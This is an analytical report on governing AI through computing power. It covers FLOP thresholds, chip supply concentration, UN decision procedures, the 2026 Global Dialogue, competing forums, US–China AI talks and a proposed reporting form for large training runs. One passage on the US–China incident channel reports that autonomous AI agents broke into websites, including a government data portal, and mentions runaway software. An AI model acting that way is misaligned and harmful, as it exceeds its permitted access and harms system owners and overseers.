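# How multilateral institutions can govern AI through computing power, and what stands in the way

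## What compute-based governance is, and how UN bodies make decisions

Compute-based governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power that AI systems need. People in the field call computing power "compute", and use the word for both the processing and the chips and data centres that supply it. Governments can count chips, require companies to report very large uses of them, restrict who may buy them, or forbid some uses. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, defines compute governance broadly as the rules and policies for overseeing both access to advanced computing resources and their use.

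*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the argument for compute-based governance its present form. Nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere wrote the paper, and they credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to notice the point. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, now co-chairs the UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence ("the Panel" in this report).

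Sastry and colleagues think control over compute could help governments in three ways. Governments could see who is building what, for instance through an international register of AI chips. They could steer resources, for example by paying for universities' access to chips. And they could enforce rules, such as by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. The nineteen co-authors disagree about which of these measures would be wise.

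### Measuring computation

The basic unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros, and each step up in the exponent means ten times as much. FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, the number of operations it can do in a second. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* puts the cost of training a model with 10²³ FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the largest models need more than a thousand times as much computation.

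Training compute is the total FLOP that a developer spends to produce a model. Inference compute is what the model then uses each time it answers a question. One training run uses vastly more compute than one answer, but popular models answer millions of people a day, and ITU notes that most compute goes to operating models rather than training them. The research group Epoch AI informally estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories. So a rule about training covers a minority of the world's AI computation. Its appeal is that it applies before a new model exists, when a regulator can still ask for safety tests.

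A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. Suppose that a developer must notify a regulator before any training run of more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in a US executive order of 2023, since revoked. The fastest system of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and a top speed of 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, according to Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which works out at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for each chip. Real training runs reach only part of the top speed; call that share, the utilisation, 40%. A company that trains on 10,000 such chips for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) then uses

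10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

and need not notify anyone. With 40,000 chips over the same 90 days the total is about 1.2 × 10²⁶, and it must. Nothing in this arithmetic settles whether the model is dangerous. It picks out a small number of very large runs for somebody to examine.

Where to set a compute threshold and what happens above it are separate choices. A regulated threshold requires the developer of a run above it to report the run, obtain a licence or accept monitoring, while a strict threshold bans the run.

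### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

Data, algorithms and compute are the three technical inputs to an AI system, and a regulator could in principle target any of them. Sastry and colleagues prefer compute because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated. Each of these four claims is mostly accurate, but the exceptions matter to anyone drafting an agreement.

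A large AI training run is hard to hide. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described data centres the size of several football fields, which held tens of thousands of chips and drew dozens of megawatts. Pilz and colleagues estimated that a year later the Colossus supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households. Satellites can photograph such a site, and a grid operator has to connect it. But an inspector can learn little from a photograph about the computation inside. Most large data centres host ordinary computing, and distinguishing AI work from the rest requires information from the owner. A determined state could also build underground, at considerable cost, or a developer could spread one run over several sites, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5.

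Excludability means that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published algorithms are not excludable, because anyone can easily copy them. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Chips can be smuggled, however. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. The data do not prove this, but the sum is large enough that a treaty based on controlling chip sales would need its own way to find diverted chips.

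Compute is easy to count because chips come in whole numbers and each chip model has a measurable speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good unit for the skill of an engineering team. But governments care about what an AI system can do, and compute is only a rough stand-in for that, as Sastry and colleagues themselves point out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4, yet does about as well on several tests because its training data was selected more carefully. Parameters and FLOP are different measures of size, but the same caution applies to FLOP.

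The case for compute-based governance looks strongest in the supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make the chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of them. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) puts each company's share of the world market for its step at 80% or more, a figure it takes from the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The top three firms together hold more than 60% in each of the markets for the memory chips AI needs, cloud services and paid access to large models.

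Stanford HAI gives a lower figure for Nvidia than the Panel does, crediting it with just over 60% of the world's AI compute, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. The figures probably differ because Stanford HAI counts installed capacity, including chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, while the Panel's figure concerns a market. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

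This concentration is awkward for the United Nations. A handful of governments could in practice stop the flow of advanced chips without any UN text, and the United States has restricted sales to China since 2022. Taiwan, home of TSMC, the company that makes almost every leading AI chip, has no seat at the UN and could not sign a UN treaty in the ordinary way. The Panel's report gives TSMC's location only as "East Asia".

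### Where the compute is

The Panel also reports that the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. A cluster is a set of chips that work together as one machine.

"Known" here means included in a list the Panel relies on, which Pilz and colleagues compiled from company announcements, existing rankings and web searches. They estimate that the list captures between 10 and 20% of existing capacity. It includes none of Apple's systems and about half of Meta's, and it probably covers government machines better than corporate ones because governments publish more. One additional large system could noticeably change the distribution. In the same data, China's share rises to about 40% at the start of 2022 and then falls, but Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that happened or whether it reflects gaps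 in their coverage.

They nevertheless consider the country shares broadly representative after checking them against other sources, which seems fair for most purposes. A five-to-one American lead could shrink a good deal without changing the politics. The figures are precise enough for a delegate to say safely that most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, but anyone who wants to write 75% into a formula for quotas or financial contributions should ask for better data first.

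The shares show where the machines are, but not who uses them or, in some cases, who owns them. A company in Paris or Nairobi can rent chips in Virginia. The shares are also old by the standards of the field. Pilz and colleagues counted the equivalent of about 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China as of March 2025. Stanford HAI puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, after growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022. Clusters missing from the list explain part of the difference. Pilz and colleagues think true capacity was five to ten times their count, which would be roughly 5 to 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide in March 2025. New construction probably explains the rest.

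Ownership is also concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. States negotiate at the UN, but the duties in a compute agreement would fall mostly on firms like these, through the laws of the country with authority over them.

### How a text moves through the United Nations

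UN work on a new subject starts with a mandate, which is a decision, normally in a General Assembly resolution, on what a particular body must produce and by when. Delegations return to its wording for years, because the simplest way to oppose a proposal is to argue that it falls outside the mandate.

The next step is a draft, which may come from a group of sponsoring states or from two ambassadors whom the president of the Assembly appoints as co-facilitators. The co-facilitators circulate a first version (the "zero draft"), hear objections in informal meetings and revise it. Square brackets mark the words still in dispute. Most of the bargaining takes place at this stage, before any formal session.

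Most drafts go next to one of the Assembly's six main committees, which divide the agenda by subject. All 193 member states sit on every committee, so the committee result nearly always matches the final one. A draft passes in committee with a simple majority of those present and voting. If the text would cost money, the budget committee reviews the cost. The plenary, which is the full Assembly in formal session, then adopts or rejects the text. A simple majority is enough for most subjects, but the UN Charter requires two thirds on "important questions", including recommendations about international peace and security. Abstentions do not count as votes.

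UN bodies usually adopt a text by consensus, without a vote, after the chair asks whether anyone objects and nobody does. In the General Assembly, an objection only leads to a vote, which the objector may well lose, but at a conference whose rules require consensus, a single state can block the text.

The Panel's creation shows how this process works when it moves quickly. As the Indian news site Onmanorama (2026) recounts, member states promised such a body in the Global Digital Compact, the declaration on technology they adopted at a 2024 summit. They then negotiated its terms, and the Assembly established it in August 2025, eleven months after the summit. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, the draft went to the plenary without a committee stage, and no state asked for a vote. The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The United Nations (2026) scheduled the first Global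 Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly meeting where governments discuss such findings, for the following week in Geneva.

### What a resolution does, and what a treaty does

The General Assembly can pass resolutions that instruct the UN itself, for instance to set up a panel or convene a conference, but it can only make recommendations to states, except when it sets their contributions to the UN budget. If the Assembly asked all governments to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a government that ignored the request would not break any law. It might still face political consequences, and states sometimes copy a resolution's language into a later treaty or their own legislation. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member state, but each of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, has a veto.

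A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and making one is slow. Negotiators first adopt the text, which fixes the wording. States then sign it to signal that they intend to join. Each state next ratifies the treaty, giving its formal consent, usually after a vote in its parliament. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications its text requires.

Three treaties that began with General Assembly mandates give an idea of the time this takes.

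| Treaty | Mandate for a negotiating conference | Adoption | Entry into force | Ratifications needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | December 2009 | April 2013 | December 2014 | 50 | 5 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | December 2016 | July 2017 | January 2021 | 50 | 4 years |
| High seas biodiversity agreement | December 2017 | June 2023 | January 2026 | 60 | 8 years |

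These totals understate how long the process took, because preparatory work had started three years earlier for the arms trade treaty and two and a half years earlier for the high seas treaty. The nuclear ban was the fastest because none of the nine states with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations, so the negotiators had less to disagree about. None of those nine states has joined the treaty.

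The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- to fivefold each year, according to data from Pilz and colleagues. If that growth continued and an AI treaty took only four years to go from mandate to entry into force, as the nuclear ban did, the largest run would be more than 250 times as large at the end of that period as at the start.

### Two states with the compute, 193 with a vote

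Rules about very large amounts of compute would bind few states directly. Organisations in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and those in all other countries produced 13, according to the Panel's United Nations report. The gap is wider for frontier models, the most capable models of their time. The writer Dror Poleg, who charted Epoch AI's figures up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute behind them. His chart covers a selected database, so smaller national efforts may be missing. A duty to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would fall on perhaps one or two dozen companies, nearly all of them under the US or Chinese government.

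UN procedure distributes influence differently. In the General Assembly, the United States and Tuvalu each have one vote. The Panel, citing the UN's trade and development body, counts 118 countries, more than half of the Assembly's members and predominantly in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Those states could pass a resolution on compute over American and Chinese objections, and could even launch a treaty, but the countries it was about would stay out, as happened with the nuclear ban. Washington and Beijing might also agree on a reporting rule that other delegations see no benefit in. A proposal therefore has to give the United States and China a reason to accept duties that fall almost entirely on them, and give the other 191 members a reason to spend time negotiating and voting on duties that would hardly affect them.

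## Choosing the forum and the mandate

A government that wants an international body to act on compute should decide what the body is for before choosing which one to ask. Such a body could do four jobs. It could establish facts, such as how much compute exists, who has it and how fast the largest training runs are growing. It could agree on definitions and reporting, so that FLOP totals from Hangzhou and San Francisco are comparable. It could widen access for countries that have few chips. Or it could limit what people do with compute and check that they comply.

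These jobs need very different powers. Scientists can estimate the size of a data centre from company announcements and satellite photographs without anyone's consent. A ban on training runs above some threshold would achieve little unless the governments with authority over the chips accept it and let outsiders inspect them. A proposal that bundles all four jobs also gives every state that dislikes limits a reason to block the rest.

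Existing bodies have mandates for three of the jobs. The Panel's mandate is to establish facts, and the General Assembly asked it for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year.

On access, ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, lead a working group of more than 60 UN bodies. In December 2025 the Assembly asked this group to map the help available to countries that want to build their AI capacity. Officials presented the result in a July 2026 session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The group had found 623 programmes across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 of the programmes involved more than one body. AI tools and research publications far outnumbered training.

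Definitions and reporting belong partly to ITU, which writes technical standards, and partly to the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process includes a questionnaire in which companies building advanced AI describe how they manage its risks. The scheme is voluntary and run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Governments updated the scheme in May 2026, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

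No UN body has the job of limiting or checking the use of compute for civilian AI. Governments that impose limits do so through national law, mainly export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that export arms and sensitive technology, coordinates some of those controls.

### What resolution 79/325 lets the Dialogue do

The UN General Assembly created both the Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance ("the Dialogue") in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). A delegate who raises compute in the Dialogue can expect others to quote parts of the four-page resolution in reply.

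The Assembly set up the Dialogue to discuss cooperation, share best practices and facilitate open discussions, but gave it no power to negotiate, adopt or recommend anything. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper from New York University, calls it a "non-negotiating format" and notes that the UN allocated no new regular budget money for it. In the resolution, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue within existing resources, which rules out a staff large enough to collect and compare reports on training runs.

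The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion, none of which is the regulation of compute. Computing power comes up once, under capacity gaps, where the aim is to "build capacity in high-performance computing" in developing countries. But the list is open-ended, because it begins with the word "including", and a common way of reporting large training runs would fit under any of three listed subjects: safe and trustworthy AI systems, the compatibility of different countries' rules, and transparency and oversight. A delegation could therefore make a good case that the mandate allows discussion of a common reporting method, but the Dialogue cannot adopt one.

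The Panel and the Dialogue may not address military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from June 2025, said the resolution "focuses on" the non-military domain. The Assembly's final version limited "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" to that domain. This is stricter because it restricts the two bodies' later work as well as the scope of the resolution.

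One argument for leaving military uses out was that they divide the UN's members sharply. For that reason Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay from the time of the UN's earlier advisory body on AI, recommended that the UN start with civilian matters. He cited the 2023 vote on the General Assembly's first resolution about autonomous weapons. The resolution was not binding, yet Russia, India and three other countries voted against it, and China was among eight that abstained.

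The military exclusion causes more trouble for compute than for most subjects, because the same chips can train a customer-service chatbot in March and a targeting system in April. Any reporting rule from the Dialogue would cover only civilian training runs, so a government could exempt a data centre by calling it military. Drafters could reduce the problem by asking states to declare the total compute at each site but not its purpose, though some delegations would probably object that even this touches on defence.

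The Dialogue can produce two kinds of text. After each yearly session the two co-chairs, ambassadors appointed by the president of the Assembly, write their own summary, which no government has to agree with. The Assembly later wanted a firmer text, so it told the co-chairs of the second Dialogue to consult governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the 2024 Global Digital Compact. These consultations are the only point in the process at which governments must agree on words about AI governance, so they are the obvious place to add a sentence about compute.

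The Assembly may also decide at that review whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Although the resolution calls the Dialogue annual, it fixes arrangements only for 2026 and 2027. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a Brookings meeting in July 2026 took this to mean that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. The resolution assigns the review to the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, although their briefing places it in May 2027, alongside the Dialogue's next session. A delegation therefore has some months after the Dialogue meets to turn a common understanding into a proper mandate.

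### What came out of Geneva

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired it, and 163 countries sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts total attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers.

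Before anyone spoke, the organisers had classified compute as a question of access. They grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes, and the United Nations listed high-performance computing under "Bridging AI divides" rather than under the theme on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

The co-chairs' summary seems to have kept it there. An abstract of it, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, sets out four areas of "emerging convergence":

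- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to bring them together.

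The abstract mentions computing power only in the second of these, and the remedies that follow are investment, capacity-building and access to technology. CADE likewise mentions computing power only in connection with calls for more investment. Neither account of the summary contains a compute threshold, a duty to report training runs or a limit on use. Judging by the headline conclusions, Geneva addressed unequal access to compute but not its regulation.

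This is roughly what governments had asked for. The co-chairs received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the session. Tanner and colleagues write that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. States without large data centres have many reasons to want chips, and they have no training runs to report.

The United States took little part in the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues describe its participation as working-level, with remarks from a White House science adviser about adoption and economic growth. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, write of the "absence of the United States" and its decision to stay outside or on the periphery. "Absence" is too strong, since an American official did speak, but neither account suggests that the United States came to negotiate.

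Aneja and Gupta's main complaint is that the UN has no legal authority to turn the Dialogue's discussions into enforceable commitments. They want it to move towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for frontier AI companies. They are right about the weakness, but the co-chairs cannot fix it, because member states limited the mandate to discussion and only they can change it.

### From Bridgetown to New York

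UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" at the close of an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news report carried by allAfrica, says the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures.

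Compute is not on the list, but a delegation could still bring it into the framework. A rule about "advanced AI models" has to define which models are advanced, and that definition could include a compute threshold. This would avoid a separate fight about whether the UN should regulate chips.

The call has no legal weight. A Secretary-General can propose discussions, but the mandate must come from states. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor could let the idea drop. There was still some political interest in Bridgetown. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a foreign AI company's models in an emergency, and wanted this written into the terms of sale. President Macron of France said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for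 AI Security, and that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access. Both leaders were describing the power of customers, which small states have even without chips.

The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3–4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, ambassadors Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, whose companies make much of the world's AI memory, will run the consultations on common understandings. A government that wants compute in the text should therefore approach them well before May. It might propose "a common format for the voluntary reporting of large civilian training runs". "Format" avoids suggesting a new legal duty, "voluntary" gives Washington less to object to, and "civilian" keeps the proposal within the mandate.

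### How the forums compare

Eight existing forums could plausibly take on some part of the work.

| Forum | Members | How it decides | Legal force | Military uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Discussion only; governments are to agree "common understandings" in 2027 | None | Excluded |
| ITU | 194 states; companies take part in technical work | Usually consensus, with votes possible | Technical standards are voluntary; radio rules bind | States keep their freedom over military radio |
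| OECD and G7 reporting | 38 OECD members; seven G7 states and the EU | Consensus | Voluntary; companies answer the questions | Not a subject of the scheme |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States, the UK, the EU, Japan and Kenya; not China | Agreement among the institutes | None; joint tests and guidance | Not its subject, though members test for weapons risks |
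| Council of Europe AI convention | European and other states that choose to join; not China | Every party must accept an amendment | Binds states that ratify | National defence excluded |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 states, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and Russia; not China | Consensus | None; members apply shared lists through national law | Arms are a main subject |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 states have signed its founding agreement | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
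| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Two states | Both must agree | Political understanding | Included |

The only AI treaty in the table is the convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. The convention commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or companies use AI. It has no compute threshold. Negotiators could in theory add one, but every party would have to accept the amendment, and it would still not cover China or any data centre with a military purpose.

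The Wassenaar Arrangement comes closest to limiting compute. Its members keep a common list of goods that need an export licence, and the list includes computers above a certain calculating speed. But the arrangement covers only exports, so it doesn't apply to a company that trains a model at home on chips it already owns. Russia is also a member and can block changes to the list, which is one reason the United States and its allies have coordinated recent chip controls elsewhere.

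China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, with a headquarters planned for Shanghai, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capability. Speakers at the Brookings meeting described it as more about optics than clear commitments, and noted that no Western and few African countries had joined. The participants had their own loyalties, and they met only days after the signing, which is early to judge an organisation. Still, the available evidence suggests that its purpose is to give countries access to AI, which would make it an odd place to negotiate limits.

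The United States launched its own organisation, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and minerals. By June 2026, its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including the Netherlands, home of ASML. Taiwan endorsed the same principles in a separate joint statement, an arrangement that a UN body could not easily use. The State Department has also offered funding for a system that would record where chip shipments come from, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports and customs. The system is meant to speed up trade, but because it would identify chips at customs, it is close to the chip register that some researchers want under international control.

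### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The smallest forum, between the United States and China, covers about nine tenths of the known compute. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry announced much the same but kept the word AI.

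Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous software agents broke into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If such agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction but finds it unclear how either side would give that assurance.

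A government that reports runaway software could make such a message more informative by saying roughly how much computing power the software is using and in which data centres. The other government could then judge the scale of the problem and watch for traffic from those places. Neither government has published anything to suggest that they have discussed this.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The main addition was a reported agreement on military AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. However, VOA's *US, China leaders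 agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. The evidence for it is Bessent's television interview, with some support from the Chinese side. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but in that account he did not mention military decisions.

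Before the meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, the Chinese government's summary promised greater cooperation on AI, while The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. So the Shenzhen meeting added an oral understanding about military AI, which the UN Dialogue cannot address, but neither government has announced anything on compute.

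The two countries were moving apart on compute. Three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted the remote use of advanced chips, so that Chinese companies could not rent abroad the chips they were not allowed to buy. China objected. Trump had told reporters in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that because it was ahead he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A form on which American companies report how much compute they used, and on which chips, would open it up slightly. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

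There are faint signs in the other direction. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* mentions a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders want regulations, and describes the dialogue as a place where the two governments can notify each other of AI threats. In the same week, according to VOA, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Trump may accept rules he makes with Xi but reject rules from the UN, which would reconcile the two remarks. If so, a compute proposal has a better chance in Washington if it is first presented as a bilateral matter, whatever UN members later do with it.

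### Universal membership or small groups

Camelli and de Mooij make the usual case for the UN. They concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that rules made in a club would reflect its members' power. The UN brings together states that regulate AI and states that are only affected by it. Guterres said that 111 of the countries in Geneva had never taken part in any discussion on AI. A rule that all of them helped to write is harder to dismiss as a way for rich countries to keep others out.

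The practical argument for broad membership is probably stronger. Chips can be moved, so if only the United States, Europe and Japan require reports on large training runs, a developer can avoid reporting by renting a data centre in another country. Only five or ten countries may matter for training runs today, but nobody knows which ones will host the big data centres of 2032, and it is easier to get a country's agreement before it has something to lose.

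Those who prefer small groups argue that compute and the ability to regulate it are both concentrated now. The United States alone could impose a reporting requirement on most of the world's largest developers. Bringing 190 more governments into the negotiation would add demands and delays but barely increase the amount of compute the rule covers.

That would be decisive if a small group with the right members existed. The G7, the OECD, Pax Silica and the network of safety institutes all leave out China, and the World AI Cooperation Organization has no Western members. Participants at the Brookings meeting worried that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together entrench two camps in AI governance. For compute, this would mean two sets of definitions. Only the bilateral dialogue brings together the two main holders of compute, and it has so far avoided the subject. The choice is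 therefore between a fast group that has most of the compute but excludes China, a slow one that includes everybody, and talks between two governments that don't trust each other.

People briefly hoped that a single new institution would make the choice unnecessary. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, and Guterres supported the idea. Nabil objected that nuclear energy depends on physical material, whereas most of what AI needs is digital and easy to obtain. That objection has less force against an agency that only counted chips and large runs, because computing power depends on physical chips. His stronger objection is that governments broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous, but there is no similar agreement about which AI risks are serious.

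The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024. It expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and functions, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way. A scientific panel assesses the evidence, a universal convention sets general aims, separate funds pay for projects, and smaller groups of large economies bargain among themselves.

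Carnegie divides the work into four functions that nearly match the jobs set out above: scientific understanding, norms and standards, shared benefits, and collective security. Some of these suit universal bodies and others suit coalitions of capable states. Work can start with voluntary texts that larger or more formal bodies take over later. For compute, the Panel would supply the estimates, the OECD or ITU would supply the definitions, and UN agencies would work on access. Limits, if they ever came, would start with the United States and China.

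Carnegie points out that overlapping bodies leave gaps, duplicate each other's work and let states that dislike one forum move to a friendlier one, a practice known as forum shopping. With compute, for example, American companies might report to the OECD and Chinese companies to an organisation in Shanghai. If each body counted FLOP in its own way, nobody could add up the totals. Carnegie's remedy is to negotiate shared principles at the start. At the Brookings meeting, one speaker said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra. The Dialogue has a modest claim to that role because its mandate includes discussing the compatibility of different approaches.

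Some version of this is the best option available, mainly because no single forum has both the right members and the right powers. But the Carnegie paper is more a description of how AI governance is likely to look than a guide to what a diplomat should do next, which depends on the particular text being negotiated.

### An example: a reporting form for large training runs

Suppose a delegation wants a common one-page form for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer would enter its name and home country, the total FLOP and how it was counted, the number and model of the chips, the dates of the run, the data centre's country, and the safety tests it carried out. A company that trained on 40,000 chips for 90 days, as in the earlier calculation, would enter about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

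Agreeing on a reporting form is much easier than making anyone fill it in. The OECD could probably produce one soonest, since companies already answer its questionnaire, which would need only an extra page. The safety institutes could test a draft on a few past training runs to see whether two teams with the same records calculate the same compute total. Neither group includes China, and political backing for the questionnaire looks weak because G7 leaders did not mention the Hiroshima process, which it is part of, in the texts from their June 2026 summit.

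ITU could turn the method of counting FLOP into a technical standard. It already works on AI benchmarks, and American and Chinese companies both take part in its standards work, which makes it a better place than the OECD to settle what the total includes. The standard would still be voluntary, and the rivalry between the two countries also affects ITU, whose leadership elections have become increasingly contentious, according to Carnegie.

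The Dialogue could discuss the form in May 2027 but could not adopt it. If governments agreed, the co-chairs could include the idea among the common understandings. The General Assembly could then approve the form in a resolution, by majority vote if necessary, and invite all states to use it. The Assembly did something similar in 1991, when it created the UN Register of Conventional Arms. States voluntarily report their imports and exports of tanks, warships and other major weapons to the register on a standard form.

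Several forums are unsuited to the task. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers exports, so it doesn't apply to domestic training runs. The Council of Europe convention would need an amendment that every party accepts. The World AI Cooperation Organization could adopt a form for its own members, but the American companies with the most compute would have no reason to use it.

If the United States and China agreed on the form, it could cover nearly every run above the threshold, but they are the least likely to agree soon. An American executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The government decides which models count as "covered frontier models" in a classified process. Washington might therefore accept a voluntary form but refuse to publish the entries. Both governments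 would have to disclose less if each kept its companies' forms and shared only the number of runs above the threshold.

A sensible order would be for the OECD and the safety institutes to draft and test the form, ITU to standardise the counting method, and the General Assembly to invite every state to use the result. Washington and Beijing could use a short version in their own dialogue. ITU should be involved early, because if Chinese experts first see the counting method when the rich countries have finished it, they will have good reason to write their own.

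China stopped reporting to the arms register in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its own arms sales to Taiwan, and resumed only in 2007. A compute form that required states to report where chips were made would invite the same dispute over Taiwan. The drafters can leave that question out, because the number and model of the chips are enough to calculate FLOP.

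## Bringing technical expertise into the negotiation

Diplomats who negotiate about compute will need experts for three jobs. The first is to assess the science, for example how closely a model's training compute tracks what it can do. The second is to advise on what is feasible, such as whether a company can report the FLOP in a training run without revealing how it trains its models. The third, if governments want to check each other's declarations, is to design and test a method for doing so. In climate, ozone and nuclear diplomacy, governments gave these jobs to three quite different groups.

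### Assessing the science: the climate panel

Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, through the UN's weather and environment agencies, to assess published research. It does no research of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments chooses the authors, who work unpaid. A full cycle of reports takes five to seven years, much of it spent on review. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000 comments.

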